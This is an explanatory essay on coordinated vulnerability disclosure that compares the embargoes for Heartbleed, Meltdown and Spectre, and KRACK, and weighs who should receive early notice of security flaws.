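- 06:10: Sidhpurwala wrote to the distributions' private mailing list. The planned publication date was 9 April, which gave them a little over two days.
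- About 15:30: NCSC-FI reported Codenomicon's discovery to OpenSSL.
- 16:53: OpenSSL's developers had committed the fix, but still privately.
- 17:27: the first public notice of the fix went out, according to Weimer (2014), the German researcher who had been at the DNS meeting in Redmond.
- 17:49: OpenSSL announced the patched version.
- 18:00 and 19:00: CloudFlare published a blog post, and Codenomicon opened heartbleed.com, a website it had registered two days earlier.
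- 20:37: OpenSSL sent out its security advisory.

OpenSSL therefore abandoned the embargo within two hours of the Finnish report. Seifried suspected that OpenSSL had reasoned that if two groups had independently found the bug and could reproduce it, attackers probably could too, so waiting two more days would only keep the owners of vulnerable servers from learning about it. *How do you fix two-thirds of the web in secret?* explains the decision slightly differently, saying that OpenSSL did not know who had tipped off the Finnish agency and had to assume that the secret was out. A Codenomicon employee also believed that the news had leaked, though he did not know where. In tweets that Solar Designer (2014) copied into the thread, the employee described an "independent co-discovery" that the firm had meant to disclose responsibly before the leak.

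The evidence favours independent rediscovery, which is a risk in every embargo. Eronen said that Codenomicon found the bug while adding features to its testing tools. His agency, NCSC-FI, then spent a few hours reproducing it and a couple of days writing a technical report and preparing to contact vendors. It also asked CERT/CC for an identifier for "a critical issue in OpenSSL", without giving details. Two groups were preparing to disclose the same flaw, and they could not coordinate until NCSC-FI contacted OpenSSL, four days after hearing from Codenomicon.

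Whether OpenSSL was right to publish is debatable. The bug had gone unreported for two years before two teams found it within a fortnight. A developer could reasonably take that as a sign that more people were now looking in the same place, though it doesn't prove that anyone malicious had found the bug. Eronen thought the embargo should have continued. He told Fairfax that many websites would then have patched before the public announcement, although he accepted that telling more people made leaks more likely. As a compromise, he suggested warning vendors that something major was coming so they could prepare.

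The later traffic measurements support Eronen's view, because they show that attacks began after publication, but OpenSSL didn't have those measurements on 7 April.

### The dispute over Google's conduct

Few people objected to Google patching its own servers. Seifried, whose employer had received less than a day's notice, called it "completely understandable". Critics objected that Google waited at least 11 days to tell OpenSSL and told some other companies first.

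Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, told Fairfax that Google had been selfish and unethical in telling its friends about the bug before it told the only people who could repair the library. Lani Refiti of the Australian Information Security Association asked why Google had not reported the bug at once, but he thought OpenSSL had also waited too long to disclose it. An anonymous security specialist at a large Linux distribution wanted vendors to have at least three days' notice, and ideally seven, of flaws in code as widely used as OpenSSL.

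Defenders emphasised how quickly the disclosure had happened. Patrick Gray, who hosts a security podcast, noted that the bug had existed for two years and doubted that 11 more days had made much difference to the public. The researcher Troy Hunt pointed out that Google might have had a million servers to update. Under its published policy, Google promised to tell vendors immediately only about critical bugs that attackers were already exploiting, and it reportedly had no sign that anyone was exploiting Heartbleed. Gray also defended telling only a few people. In his experience, advance-notice schemes "always leak like sieves", and it was safest to tell individuals one trusted personally.

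Casey Ellis, who ran the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, took a position between them. He thought that Google would have been irresponsible not to patch, but that the news had spread to people who didn't need it.

Gray's argument about the 11 days can be roughly tested. OpenSSL planned to publish on 9 April, eight days after Google's report. If Google had reported the bug on 21 March and OpenSSL had worked at the same pace, publication would have come on 29 March, five days before Codenomicon's discovery. The distributions would have had their two days, and no second report would have interrupted them. OpenSSL might have worked more slowly, and Google would have had to patch its servers during the embargo instead of before it. But although the bug had gone unreported for two years, someone else could still find it within a fortnight, and Google's delay used up time that the distributions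 turned out to need.

The US government was not warned either. The White House said no federal agency knew of the flaw before it became public in April, and denied a Bloomberg report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had exploited it for years. Nextgov's *Google Knew About Heartbleed and Didn't Tell the Government* reported an explanation from Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union. He said agencies share information with each other, so a company that warned one of them couldn't be sure the NSA wouldn't use the flaw to break into private communications. An organisation with many systems to protect can still be a bad choice for early notice if others suspect it would use the flaw itself.

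### Should content delivery networks have come first?

The best defence of telling CloudFlare and Akamai early is that they run content delivery networks, whose servers deliver other companies' websites and often hold those companies' private keys. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher who also worked on the study by Durumeric's team, argued in *How do you fix two-thirds of the web in secret?* that these networks needed a head start because someone could steal a key from them without anybody noticing. Stolen keys would be less visible than stolen Yahoo passwords but would affect many more people.

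A company like CloudFlare can protect all of its customers with one repair. On the day of disclosure, Sullivan's *Staying ahead of OpenSSL vulnerabilities* announced that every site using CloudFlare for encryption already had the fix. Telling AWS early would not have had quite the same effect, because its customers ran many of the vulnerable servers on its network themselves. Yahoo ran its own services and could have fixed them with early notice. They were still vulnerable 22 hours after disclosure.

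The head start was less useful for answering the most important question about the bug, which was whether an attacker could use it to steal private keys. CloudFlare spent much of its extra time testing this, and on 11 April, after about eleven days, it reported that it had failed to extract a key from its own systems. It then invited the public to try. An update to *Message from Cloudfare concerning Heartbleed* (Dissent, 2014) reported that two people had succeeded by the next day. CloudFlare had already begun replacing its customers' certificates as a precaution, and it eventually revoked and reissued more than 100,000, according to Cloudflare's *Heartbleed Revisited*.

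Akamai made a similar mistake when it assured customers that a special way of storing keys in memory had kept them safe. Dark Reading's *Akamai Withdraws Proposed Heartbleed Patch* reports that a researcher then showed the code protected only three of the six values that make up a key, and that any one of the other three was enough to reconstruct it. Akamai began replacing every customer's key. It had been frank from the start about how little its early patch could guarantee. Securosis' *Responsibly (Heart)Bleeding* quotes a company statement that sites using Akamai were "not measurably safer" than others, because nobody knew what attackers might have taken earlier. Three days' notice could protect Akamai's customers from people who learned of the bug on 7 April, but not from anyone who might have exploited it in the previous two years.

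### What the scans showed

Durumeric and colleagues began scanning the internet on 9 April. Their scanner sent a Heartbeat request with no message and a stated length of zero. A patched server ignored it, while a vulnerable one replied with harmless filler, so the team could identify vulnerable servers without reading their memory.

By then many sites had patched, so the team had to estimate how many were vulnerable at the start. They found that 60 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular supported Heartbeat, and 91 per cent of those ran web server software known to be vulnerable, which gives an upper limit of about 55 per cent. For the lower limit, they used a survey from before the disclosure. About 33 per cent of its sites supported newer versions of TLS, which had arrived in OpenSSL together with Heartbeat, and 73 per cent of those ran vulnerable server software,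 which gives 24 per cent. Codenomicon's figure of 66 per cent was probably too high, because it was the combined market share of two popular web servers.

Two days after disclosure, 11 per cent of the popular encrypted sites were still vulnerable. At least 44 of the 100 biggest sites had been vulnerable, but only five still were after 22 hours. Patching slowed sharply after about two weeks, and 3 per cent of the popular sites remained vulnerable in early June. The scanner missed an estimated 6.5 to 10.5 per cent of vulnerable machines, so the counts after disclosure are slightly low.

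The team thought a hasty and badly coordinated disclosure had delayed patching, because major operating system vendors had no packages ready. This is plausible, but they did not compare users of distributions that had advance notice with users of distributions without it, so the size of the delay is unknown.

The team searched recorded network traffic from three research institutions and a decoy server on Amazon's network, and found no attempts to exploit Heartbleed before its public disclosure. The first attempt they found came from a computer at the University of Latvia on 8 April, 21 hours and 29 minutes after the announcement. By the end of April they had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines. A public service that let people test websites for the bug accounted for 3,964 of these, so the total overstates criminal activity.

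The traffic from the four networks showed no attacks before 7 April. This is good evidence that nobody was scanning the internet for vulnerable servers in the months the traffic covered, but weaker evidence against a careful attacker with a few chosen targets, who might never have touched those networks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had information suggesting one possible case of exploitation in November 2013.

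### Notifying the operators who hadn't patched

Three weeks after disclosure, hundreds of thousands of machines were still vulnerable, and the team used them for an experiment. The team excluded devices such as printers and firewalls, whose owners often had no patch to install, and collected email contacts for the networks that hosted the rest. They randomly divided the 4,648 contacts into two groups. On 28 April, they emailed each contact in the first group a list of the vulnerable machines on its network and a link to instructions. They sent the second group the same kind of email on 7 May.

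After eight days, just before the second group was emailed, 39.5 per cent of the notified operators had begun patching, compared with 26.8 per cent of those not yet notified. Durumeric and colleagues report this as a 47 per cent increase. About one in eight notified operators had begun by then only because of the emails. An operator counted as having begun once it had fixed a single machine on its list, so the figures don't show how many finished. The second group caught up after it was emailed, and both groups levelled off at around 57 per cent.

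The random division makes this much stronger evidence than anything else measured about Heartbleed. Seventeen operators answered a follow-up survey, and all of them already knew about the bug and had acted on it. Machines usually remained vulnerable because the operator didn't control them directly or its own scans had missed them. For these operators, a list of affected machines was more useful than another warning, though they were a small and unusually cooperative sample.

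### How OpenSSL changed its practice

Japan's coordination centre, JPCERT/CC, reported another serious flaw in OpenSSL within weeks, on 1 May 2014. This time OpenSSL told the distributions' private list on 2 June, three days before publication, and sent the details to each distribution that asked. *OpenSSL seven security fixes* (Solar Designer, 2014) reproduces Cox's timeline, which shows that the details went to Gentoo, Canonical (the company behind Ubuntu) and Amazon, all of which had been left out in April.

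The notice helped improve the fix as well as distribute it. Within hours, Red Hat found one problem with the patch and Canonical found another, and OpenSSL corrected both before the release on 5 June. If the distributions had first seen the patch on release day, their users might have found the problems instead. OpenSSL had given two major infrastructure providers, which Cox did not name, even earlier access, and had been testing the fix with them since 21 May.

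In September 2014 OpenSSL wrote down its rules for advance notice. "If you don't document something, you leave yourself open to concerns and even accusations," Rich Salz of OpenSSL told Threatpost. Makers of operating systems would get details and patches a few days before OpenSSL released a fix for a serious flaw. OpenSSL would not keep a list of trusted vendors or hand notification to an outside body such as CERT/CC, and it wanted embargoes to last days or weeks, not months. An organisation that leaked, or that never contributed useful feedback, could lose its advance notice, according to IT World Canada.

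The rules barred anyone from paying for early notice. They also barred recipients from using it in marketing, for example by telling a competitor's customers that they would have been safe with the recipient instead (The Register, 2014). OpenSSL did not say whom it had in mind, but CloudFlare's post on the day of disclosure had ended with a "friendly reminder" that the company was on top of things.

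A year later, OpenSSL (2015) judged that its policy was working well. But companies that merely used OpenSSL in their products kept asking for early notice, which put pressure on the ban on payment. In *Early access to security issues for support customers?* (2018), OpenSSL discussed selling early notice, as ISC did to customers who bought support for BIND, but worried about the work of vetting companies and maintaining non-disclosure agreements. *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020) then allowed early notice for customers with OpenSSL's Premium Support contract, the most expensive kind. In the same announcement, OpenSSL complained that pre-notification took a lot of time, since each recipient needed individual attention and patches sometimes changed until the last minute.

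That decision changed the purpose of early notice. A distribution gets early notice because it packages and tests the fix for other people, while a support customer gets it by paying and mainly uses it to protect itself. Two companies with the same exposure can therefore be treated differently because only one pays.

The notice period has also grown from the seven days or less given in 2020. Under OpenSSL's *Security Policy*, revised in June 2026, selected organisations usually receive details and patches two weeks before a release that fixes a flaw of moderate or higher severity. Everyone else usually gets a week's notice of the release date and time and the flaw's severity, which is close to the compromise Eronen suggested in 2014.

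## Meltdown and Spectre: a seven-month embargo among large companies

On 1 June 2017 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in any company's products, told Intel, AMD and Arm that their processors could reveal data they were supposed to protect. The flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, became public on 3 January 2018, after 216 days. By comparison, OpenSSL had planned to keep Heartbleed secret for eight days. Most of the companies known to have had early notice of Meltdown and Spectre were large. US-CERT, the US government team that warns the public about security flaws, learned of them only when they became public, as did CERT/CC and at least two smaller cloud companies.

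### How a discarded guess reveals a secret

A processor can run instructions much faster than memory can deliver data. To avoid waiting, it predicts which instructions the program will need next and runs them in advance, a technique known as speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, and the program continues as if those instructions had never run.

The discarded work leaves a trace in the processor's cache, a small, fast store that keeps copies of recently used data. *The Story of Meltdown and Spectre* (Horn and Gruss, 2018) compares the cache to food kept at home, which saves a trip to the shop in the middle of cooking. A program can't look inside the cache, but it can time how long data takes to arrive, and cached data arrives much faster.

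Meltdown uses this delay to read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which ordinary programs may not read. Suppose a password is stored there:

1. The attacker's program sets aside 256 blocks of its own memory, one for each value that a byte can have, and clears them all from the cache.
2. It instructs the processor to read the first byte of the password and then to load the block with that number.
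3. The program has no right to read that byte, but a vulnerable processor starts on both instructions before it enforces the rule. If the byte is 107, it loads block 107.
4. The processor then cancels both instructions. The program never receives the byte, but block 107 stays in the cache.
5. The program times a read from each of its 256 blocks. Block 107 arrives first by a wide margin, so the byte was 107, the code for the letter k.

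The attacker repeats this for each subsequent byte. According to Communications of the ACM, Meltdown worked on most Intel processors and some Arm designs, but apparently on no AMD processors.

Spectre uses the same timing trick but gets another program to read the data. Many programs check that an item exists before fetching it, for instance that a list has at least 50 entries before fetching the fiftieth. An attacker can make valid requests until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then request an item far beyond the end of the list. The processor fetches it before the check has finished, and the fetched data leaves a trace in the cache. A second form of Spectre makes the processor mispredict which code comes next. All three chip makers made processors vulnerable to Spectre.

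Heartbleed let anyone on the internet query a server, but an attacker using Meltdown or Spectre must already be running code on the machine, as Google's engineers explained in GCP Podcast's *CPU Vulnerability Security with Matt Linton and Paul Turner*. This requirement gives most home computers some protection, but it does very little for a cloud company, which rents space on one machine to many customers and lets each run whatever code they like. Web browsers also run code from the pages they open. In *Wrangling the Ghost*, Ertl (2018) presented Microsoft's list of affected barriers, which included those between customers on its Azure cloud, between Windows and the programs running on it, and between one program and another.

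### Why no company could fix the flaws alone

Nobody can rewire a processor that is already inside a computer. Manion told the Senate that most of the variants would need newly designed chips for a full solution. In the meantime, several kinds of company had to combine partial measures:

- Chip makers could change some of a processor's behaviour through microcode, a layer of low-level instructions that can be updated.
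- Computer makers had to package that microcode for each model they sold, unless the operating system delivered it.
- Operating system makers could block Meltdown by keeping most of the kernel's memory out of reach while ordinary programs run. The processor must then switch back and forth whenever a program asks the kernel for something, which slows busy servers.
- Browser makers had to protect against malicious web pages.
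- Cloud companies had to update the machines underneath their customers' systems, and some had to restart them.

In its letter to Congress, Intel (2018) said it told customers about the vulnerabilities because it mainly sells components and needs customers' help to get security updates to end users.

### From 90 days to 222

Project Zero normally publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, which in this case would have been 30 August 2017. After consulting the companies working on the fixes, it extended the deadline to 9 January 2018, 222 days after the report.

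The embargo took that long partly because the work was difficult and partly because communication was poor. Members of three companies' response teams described the problems at the Black Hat conference in August 2018, on a panel that Manion chaired. TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) reports that Google's own incident response team was not told about the flaws for 45 days. Project Zero had not told its colleagues because it treats Google like any other company. It assumed that Intel would tell them, while the chip makers assumed that Project Zero already had. Google's *Answering your questions about “Meltdown” and “Spectre”*, by contrast, told customers that the company's engineers started work when they learned of the flaws in June.

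The chip makers also rarely talked to one another, according to Christopher Robinson of Red Hat. The plans left out web browsers until late October, when Microsoft told the other companies that it had built a working attack against browsers. The main parties first met in person in early November, after their lawyers had agreed on terms to protect each company's proprietary information. Eric Doerr of Microsoft called the meeting a turning point, and Matt Linton of Google recalled that until then "we were all afraid to talk to one another". Around the same time, Paul Turner of Google explained Retpoline, a defense he had devised against one form of Spectre, to Microsoft and others.

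In 2008, the DNS vendors met 12 days after CERT/CC received its first notice. Their fix was much simpler and had to cover a simpler range of products. But five months is a long time for companies to work separately on a shared problem, and an earlier meeting might have allowed a shorter embargo.

### Public signs before the announcement

Linux runs most cloud servers, so it needed a fix too. Its developers work in public, where anyone can read each change and most of the discussion about it. Manion dated the first public information about the flaws to November 2017. By the end of the year, outsiders had noticed that kernel developers were rushing through a large change that would slow Linux down, and had explained little about why. Willison (2018) quotes an observer who thought it had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline".

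Other researchers were finding the flaws independently. On 3 December a team at Graz University of Technology in Austria, which included Gruss, finished a working Meltdown attack and emailed Intel the same day. Intel took nine days to reply. The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018) reports that when Michael Schwarz of the Graz team spoke to the company, he learned that it already knew about the flaw.

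On 2 January The Register reported a serious design flaw in Intel's processors, and the story spread to mailing lists within hours. On a FreeBSD list, one person posted a link to a purported working demonstration, while Drewery (2018) reminded readers that the embargo was still in force and that FreeBSD would probably make no official statement yet. By then the embargo was keeping FreeBSD's developers silent about something their users were discussing openly. The companies brought publication forward to 3 January, which cut the remaining preparation time from seven days to less than 24 hours, according to the programme note for the Black Hat panel *Behind the Speculative Curtain* (2018).

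Intel called this a leak, but nobody has identified a person covered by the embargo who talked. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* attributes the change of date to experts who worked out that operating system developers were preparing patches for a serious processor flaw. The patches were necessary, and the Linux ones had to be public, so there would have been a risk of outsiders noticing them however few companies Intel had told.

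### Who knew, and when

On 24 January 2018, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the chief executives of Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They asked who had proposed the embargo, when US-CERT and CERT/CC had learned of the vulnerabilities, and whether anyone had studied the embargo's effect on hospitals, power companies and other technology firms. The committee published the replies on 22 February. The table combines what the companies told Congress with what their staff and journalists reported elsewhere. It counts each head start up to 3 January.

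| Party | Position | Learned of the flaws | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD, Arm | Processor makers | 1 June 2017 | 216 days |
| Arm's architecture partners | Design their own processors to Arm's specification | By 11 June | About 7 months |
| Microsoft, Apple, Amazon | Operating systems, devices and clouds | Reportedly June, at least in part | Up to 7 months |
| Google's incident response team | Cloud and operating systems | Mid-July | About 5½ months |
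| Red Hat | Linux distribution | End of November | About 5 weeks |
| Several antivirus makers | Software closely tied to Windows | Some weeks before publication | Some weeks |
| FreeBSD | Operating system | Late December | Under 2 weeks |
| Lenovo, Alibaba, Huawei | Computer maker, cloud company, telecoms company | Before 3 January, date unknown | Unknown |
| Arm's implementation partners | Manufacture chips that Arm designed | January 2018 | Days at most |
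| US-CERT, CERT/CC | Government response team, coordinator | 3 January | None |
| DigitalOcean, Joyent | Smaller cloud companies | Publication | None |

The date for Microsoft, Apple and Amazon is the least well supported. Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry* reports that at least parts of each company had known since June, but doesn't show which parts or how many engineers could act on the information. Google's experience suggests that a company can be officially informed weeks before the people who would protect its customers are told.

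Arm told its architecture partners before its implementation partners. Kim (2018) explained in *Testimony of Joyce Kim* that architecture partners design their own processors, so only they could check whether those were vulnerable. Implementation partners use Arm's finished designs and could rely on Arm's fixes. That is a clear reason for telling them later, although the delay left them almost no time to pass the fixes to their customers.

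Intel would not name the customers it had told about the flaws. The Wall Street Journal identified Lenovo and Alibaba in a report that Fox Business carried as *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. Senator John Thune, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, later confirmed that Huawei had also known, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*.

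FreeBSD's notice came with a non-disclosure agreement and the original disclosure date of 9 January. Tetlow (2018), in *Response to Meltdown and Spectre*, told users on 8 January that fixes would be delayed because the project had heard about the flaws relatively late. FreeBSD (2018) issued its advisory on 14 March, ten weeks after the flaws became public, and the update still did not protect 32-bit systems. Manion thought some vendors might have heard late because they don't accept long embargoes, but Tetlow gave no reason for the late notice to FreeBSD.

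No single company took responsibility for the whole list of whom to tell. The companies told Congress that Project Zero had set the embargo. In its letter, Google left the decision about whom to tell to the companies that owned the flawed products, and it did not assess the wider risk of other companies' flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*. AMD told nobody. Linton said that the chip makers "owned the embargo", though he and Robinson pressed them to include more parties. Robinson had to be "very vocal" to bring in other commercial Linux companies, some of which then helped to write the fixes. Unlike in 2008, when CERT/CC had the job, nobody was responsible for searching for overlooked vendors.

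### Intel's case for a small circle

Intel's letter describes two rounds of notification. A core group developed the fixes, and once those were far enough along, Intel told selected computer makers and cloud companies what they needed to know to test and install them. Intel argued that telling more technology companies would probably not have sped up the fixes but would have made a leak more likely.

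On critical infrastructure, Intel argued that an attacker would find it hard to get code onto industrial control systems, because they mostly run one built-in program and don't accept new software. It added that even if some equipment was at risk, its operators could not have helped develop the fixes. The first point is sound for a factory controller, and Manion also advised operators of such systems not to install the updates without significant testing. But the committee had asked about healthcare and energy, and Intel's answer left out the ordinary office computers and servers that hospitals and power companies also have.

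Intel said it had intended to brief governments before 9 January but that the early disclosure prevented it. By its own account, it had briefed none of them with six days left in a planned 222-day embargo. Microsoft's standing programme for warning governments would also have been too late, since it gives them five days' notice and the flaws became public six days early. A plan to tell governments in the last week of an embargo fails if the secret comes out that week, when the most people know it.

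Google's Linton defended leaving governments out of the embargo. "We only want people who can help solve the problem involved," he told the Black Hat audience, as quoted by SC Magazine (2018), and he thought officials could have done nothing with the knowledge. US-CERT's response on the first day suggests otherwise. It initially directed the public to an advisory stating that the only way to remove the flaws fully was to replace the processor, and later told people to install the patches. The first advice was nearly correct, since Manion also thought full protection needed new hardware, but it was useless to an office manager with 200 computers. A few days' notice would have given US-CERT time to prepare better instructions.

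### Objections from Congress and CERT/CC

Members of Congress were particularly annoyed that Chinese companies had known about the flaws before the US government. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee who ran a security company, told the Journal it was a "near certainty" that Beijing knew of Intel's conversations with its Chinese partners, because the authorities there routinely monitor such communications. The researchers the Journal interviewed had no evidence that anyone had misused the information, and Alibaba called the suggestion "speculative and baseless". At Black Hat, an audience member who identified himself as a Lenovo employee said that only about a dozen people at the company had known, all in the United States.

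There were practical reasons to tell these companies. Lenovo had to deliver updates to its own computers, and Alibaba ran the largest cloud in China. Even Thune said Huawei's involvement was "perhaps necessary". The omission of a US response team is harder to explain. Arm's Joyce Kim told the Senate hearing in July that the flaws had been too complex and unprecedented. Manion said he was "stumped" by the omission and that the wait before the Department of Homeland Security was told was "probably too long", according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018).

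Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring companies that sell equipment to the government to report vulnerabilities promptly. Thune hoped the industry would change without a law. Intel declined an invitation to testify, so Kim was the only industry witness.

Thune and the House committee's chairman, Greg Walden, made a better argument in a letter to CERT/CC, writing that failure to give timely notice to companies that must test patches extensively can significantly increase the risk, as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018). This answers the part of Intel's case about infrastructure operators. Even a hospital that can't help write microcode can use early notice to find out whether the update will stop its equipment from working.

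### What surprise and haste cost

Soon after the news broke, Amazon, Google and Microsoft announced that their cloud customers were largely protected. A status page kept by CloudKarafka, which rented servers from several clouds, listed Amazon and Google as patched without a restart, Microsoft and IBM as restarted, and DigitalOcean and Rackspace as not yet patched.

"Other folks had a six-month head start," Joyent's chief technology officer, Bryan Cantrill, told the Journal. "We're scrambling." DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January. According to *A Message About Intel Security Findings* (Feinblum, 2018), it finished its work on 17 April, 104 days after the flaws became public.

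These companies were among those with the most to lose. Manion considered the danger greatest for hosting companies whose customers share machines, whereas individual users might gain little from the updates. DigitalOcean could protect its customers the same way Amazon could, by updating the underlying machines. The two companies differed in their number of customers, and Intel did not explain in its letter where it set the limit.

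Many of the fixes were also faulty. Manion gave the Senate a partial list, which included these:

- Intel's microcode made computers unstable, and several manufacturers stopped distributing the updates that contained it.
- Microsoft's first Meltdown update for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the computer. Meltdown itself only allowed reading.
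- Windows updates left some computers with AMD processors unable to start.
- Dell computers behaved unpredictably, and some Lenovo machines running SUSE Linux stopped working.
- Some antivirus programs failed after Microsoft's changes to Windows.

Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) reported that computers at the State Department were crashing after the updates.

Manion attributed these failures to the complexity of the technology and, in some cases, to a lack of time. The six lost days can't explain the worst of them. Intel had known about the flaws for seven months and Microsoft for at least two, and probably much longer, yet their updates were among the most damaging. Sometime after mid-February, Microsoft's *Update on Spectre and Meltdown security updates for Windows devices* reported that microcode updates were still not broadly available and that Microsoft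 would at first offer Intel's microcode for only some recent processors. This limited availability is hard to reconcile with Intel's 31 January statement to Congress that the industry had been ready to release effective fixes by early January.

Secrecy may have contributed to the faults of January 2018, because a small group can test only so many combinations of processor, computer and software. Testers outside the group might have caught some of the faults, as Red Hat and Canonical did with OpenSSL's patch in June 2014. Nobody has shown how many they would have caught, and wider testing would have meant telling more people about the vulnerabilities.

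The known harm from attackers is much smaller. Intel had seen no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws before publication. Kim acknowledged that Arm could not detect whether anyone had, and that researchers had seen malicious code targeting the flaws increase only after publication. Manion thought the publicity had arguably exceeded the danger and had drawn security staff away from more pressing problems. Robinson said Red Hat had rated the flaws "important" rather than "critical", and that every year it fixes flaws he considers more dangerous.

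### Was the circle too small?

Manion judged the process "reasonably successful" overall. Competing chip makers had cooperated, and large providers had protected many users at once. But he thought the companies had arguably gone too far in trying to prevent early disclosure, and that they could have told more vendors and other organisations without changing the established rules.

Manion supported this with CERT/CC's record. Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of a few leaks by organisations it had notified, but none by US-CERT or its sister teams at the Department of Homeland Security. This evidence is useful, but most of those cases involved less valuable secrets than a way to read memory on most of the world's computers. A spy agency would try harder to get this one. Manion thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this large, and he recommended shorter embargoes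 for wider groups.

Doerr defended the small circle but provided some of the best evidence against it. He was shocked that the secret had lasted so long when thousands of people were working on it. If thousands could keep it, a few dozen more at CERT/CC, FreeBSD and the smaller clouds would probably have added little risk. A set of public patches eventually gave it away. The secret may have held only because the companies chose their contacts so carefully, but they had chosen whole engineering departments.

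The timing of notice matters as much as the number of recipients. Intel could have kept the June circle small and widened it at the end of November, when Red Hat joined. FreeBSD, DigitalOcean and CERT/CC would then have had about five weeks to prepare, and the added people would have kept the secret for only the last sixth of the embargo. Public clues were already appearing by then, so secrecy was less useful and organizations left out were more likely to be caught unprepared. Five weeks would not have been enough for everyone, since Red Hat had that long and still had to rush its patches. More notice would not have fixed Intel's microcode either. But FreeBSD would probably have finished its patches before March, and US-CERT would have had time to write its advice.

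### The processor flaws that followed

Researchers kept finding related flaws, as Manion had predicted, and one known as Variant 4 became public later in 2018. This time Arm told the affected implementation partners about a month in advance, instead of in the same month. It also told the US government before publication and brought its chief architect from Cambridge to brief the Department of Homeland Security. Kim said Arm had changed its practice after discussions with both congressional committees.

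Smaller cloud companies seem to have gained less. On the day Intel announced Variant 4, DigitalOcean was working with Intel to validate the new microcode but had not installed it, and that work could have begun that morning. In May 2019 Intel disclosed Microarchitectural Data Sampling, another flaw that exposed cloud customers to one another. In an update to its post of 14 May, DigitalOcean (2019) reported that it had received Intel's microcode earlier that week and had finished installing it everywhere. This was much faster than the first round of fixes in 2018, which had taken the company more than three months, although the later flaw may also have been easier to fix.

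Robinson thought the experience had made vendors better at talking to each other, and described the change as "not night and day, but maybe dusk and dawn". All of this evidence comes from the first 16 months after Meltdown and Spectre, when Congress had recently been asking questions. It shows that Arm extended early disclosure to the US government, but it is too early to show whether the change lasted or whether other chip makers did the same.

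## Who should be told: ability to fix, reach, trust and fairness

Intel kept the circle small for Meltdown and Spectre because it thought more recipients would add risk without speeding up the fixes. Joyent objected that its larger rivals had a six-month head start. Neither answers the other, because each relies on a different criterion. Arguments over early notice usually involve four:

- Ability to fix: the party can write the patch, adapt it to its own product or test it.
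- Reach: the party can protect many users at once, without each of them having to act.
- Trust: the party will keep the secret until the agreed date and won't use the flaw to attack anyone.
- Fairness: leaving the party out would expose its users for longer than other people's users, or hand its rivals an advantage.

No list of recipients satisfies all four criteria. Each party added for fairness increases the risk of a leak. Choosing by reach favours the biggest companies, which can then attract more customers because their products are safer. A vendor that has to write its own patch may refuse to delay releasing it until the embargo ends.

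### OpenBSD and the Wi-Fi flaws

In 2017 the researcher Mathy Vanhoef found that an attacker within radio range could make a device reinstall a Wi-Fi encryption key it was already using. Reinstalling the key reset counters whose values must never repeat, and the attacker could then decrypt traffic. Vanhoef called the attacks KRACK. The fault was in the Wi-Fi security standard, so nearly every maker of Wi-Fi software had to repair its own code.

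Vanhoef told OpenBSD about the flaw on 15 July, with a suggested patch and a tentative publication date at the end of August. Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's leader, complained that it was discouraging to write a patch and then hold it for a month. As a compromise, Vanhoef let OpenBSD fix the flaw quietly. He then realised how many products were affected and asked CERT/CC for help. According to CERT/CC, it notified vendors such as Arch Linux and Aruba Networks on 28 August. Publication moved to 16 October. OpenBSD released its patch on 30 August, 47 days before the new date.

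OpenBSD had permission to patch early, so it did not break the embargo. Stefan Sperling, one of its developers, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in isopenbsdsecu.re's *Embargoes handling*. He considered six weeks already too long, and thought CERT/CC's involvement brought in US government agencies. He argued that OpenBSD didn't know who else had the information and had to assume it was spreading, so holding back the fix would have left its users exposed to anyone who already knew about the flaw. This is reasonable for someone who answers only to OpenBSD's users. But anyone who compared the old and new code might have found the flaw while every other vendor's users were still exposed. Vanhoef came to regret the compromise for that reason, although he did not report that anyone had found the flaw this way.

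His remedy was to notify OpenBSD closer to the end of future embargoes. Late notice works for a vendor that can patch in days, as OpenBSD evidently could, but it would harm users of a vendor that needs longer, as FreeBSD did with Meltdown.

People disagree about how far to trust OpenBSD. The site that reproduces Sperling's statement criticises the project but is too generous in maintaining that it never technically broke an embargo. In May 2016 OpenBSD developers published fixes for serious OpenSSL flaws too early, after mistaking the release of some minor fixes for the whole set. Ted Unangst, one of those developers, called it "our fault" in his blog post *regarding embargoes*. The next year, according to Qualys' *The Stack Clash* (2017), OpenBSD accepted an embargo until 30 May on a memory flaw that the security firm had found. It released a fix on 18 May, which would be a breach unless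 Qualys had agreed to it.

Leaving OpenBSD out did not guarantee its silence either. In 2018 de Raadt spoke at a conference about a processor flaw that was under an embargo he had not agreed to. Colin Percival, a former FreeBSD security officer, then wrote a working exploit within a couple of hours. Percival believed that someone had leaked the flaw to de Raadt, while OpenBSD said it had found the flaw independently.

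### A small host with large competitors

Telling a small cloud company such as DigitalOcean about a vulnerability protects fewer customers than telling Amazon, so a finder who wants the most protection for each extra person told will leave the smaller company out.

Unangst saw this as self-reinforcing. A company such as Cloudflare advertises that it hears about flaws early, gains customers because of it, and so has a stronger claim to hear early next time. OpenSSL forbids companies from using advance notice in marketing, but customers can still see which host was ready when a flaw was made public. The security project grsecurity, which refuses to join embargoes, argues almost the opposite, that embargoes hide the difference between fast and slow vendors because all the work happens in private.

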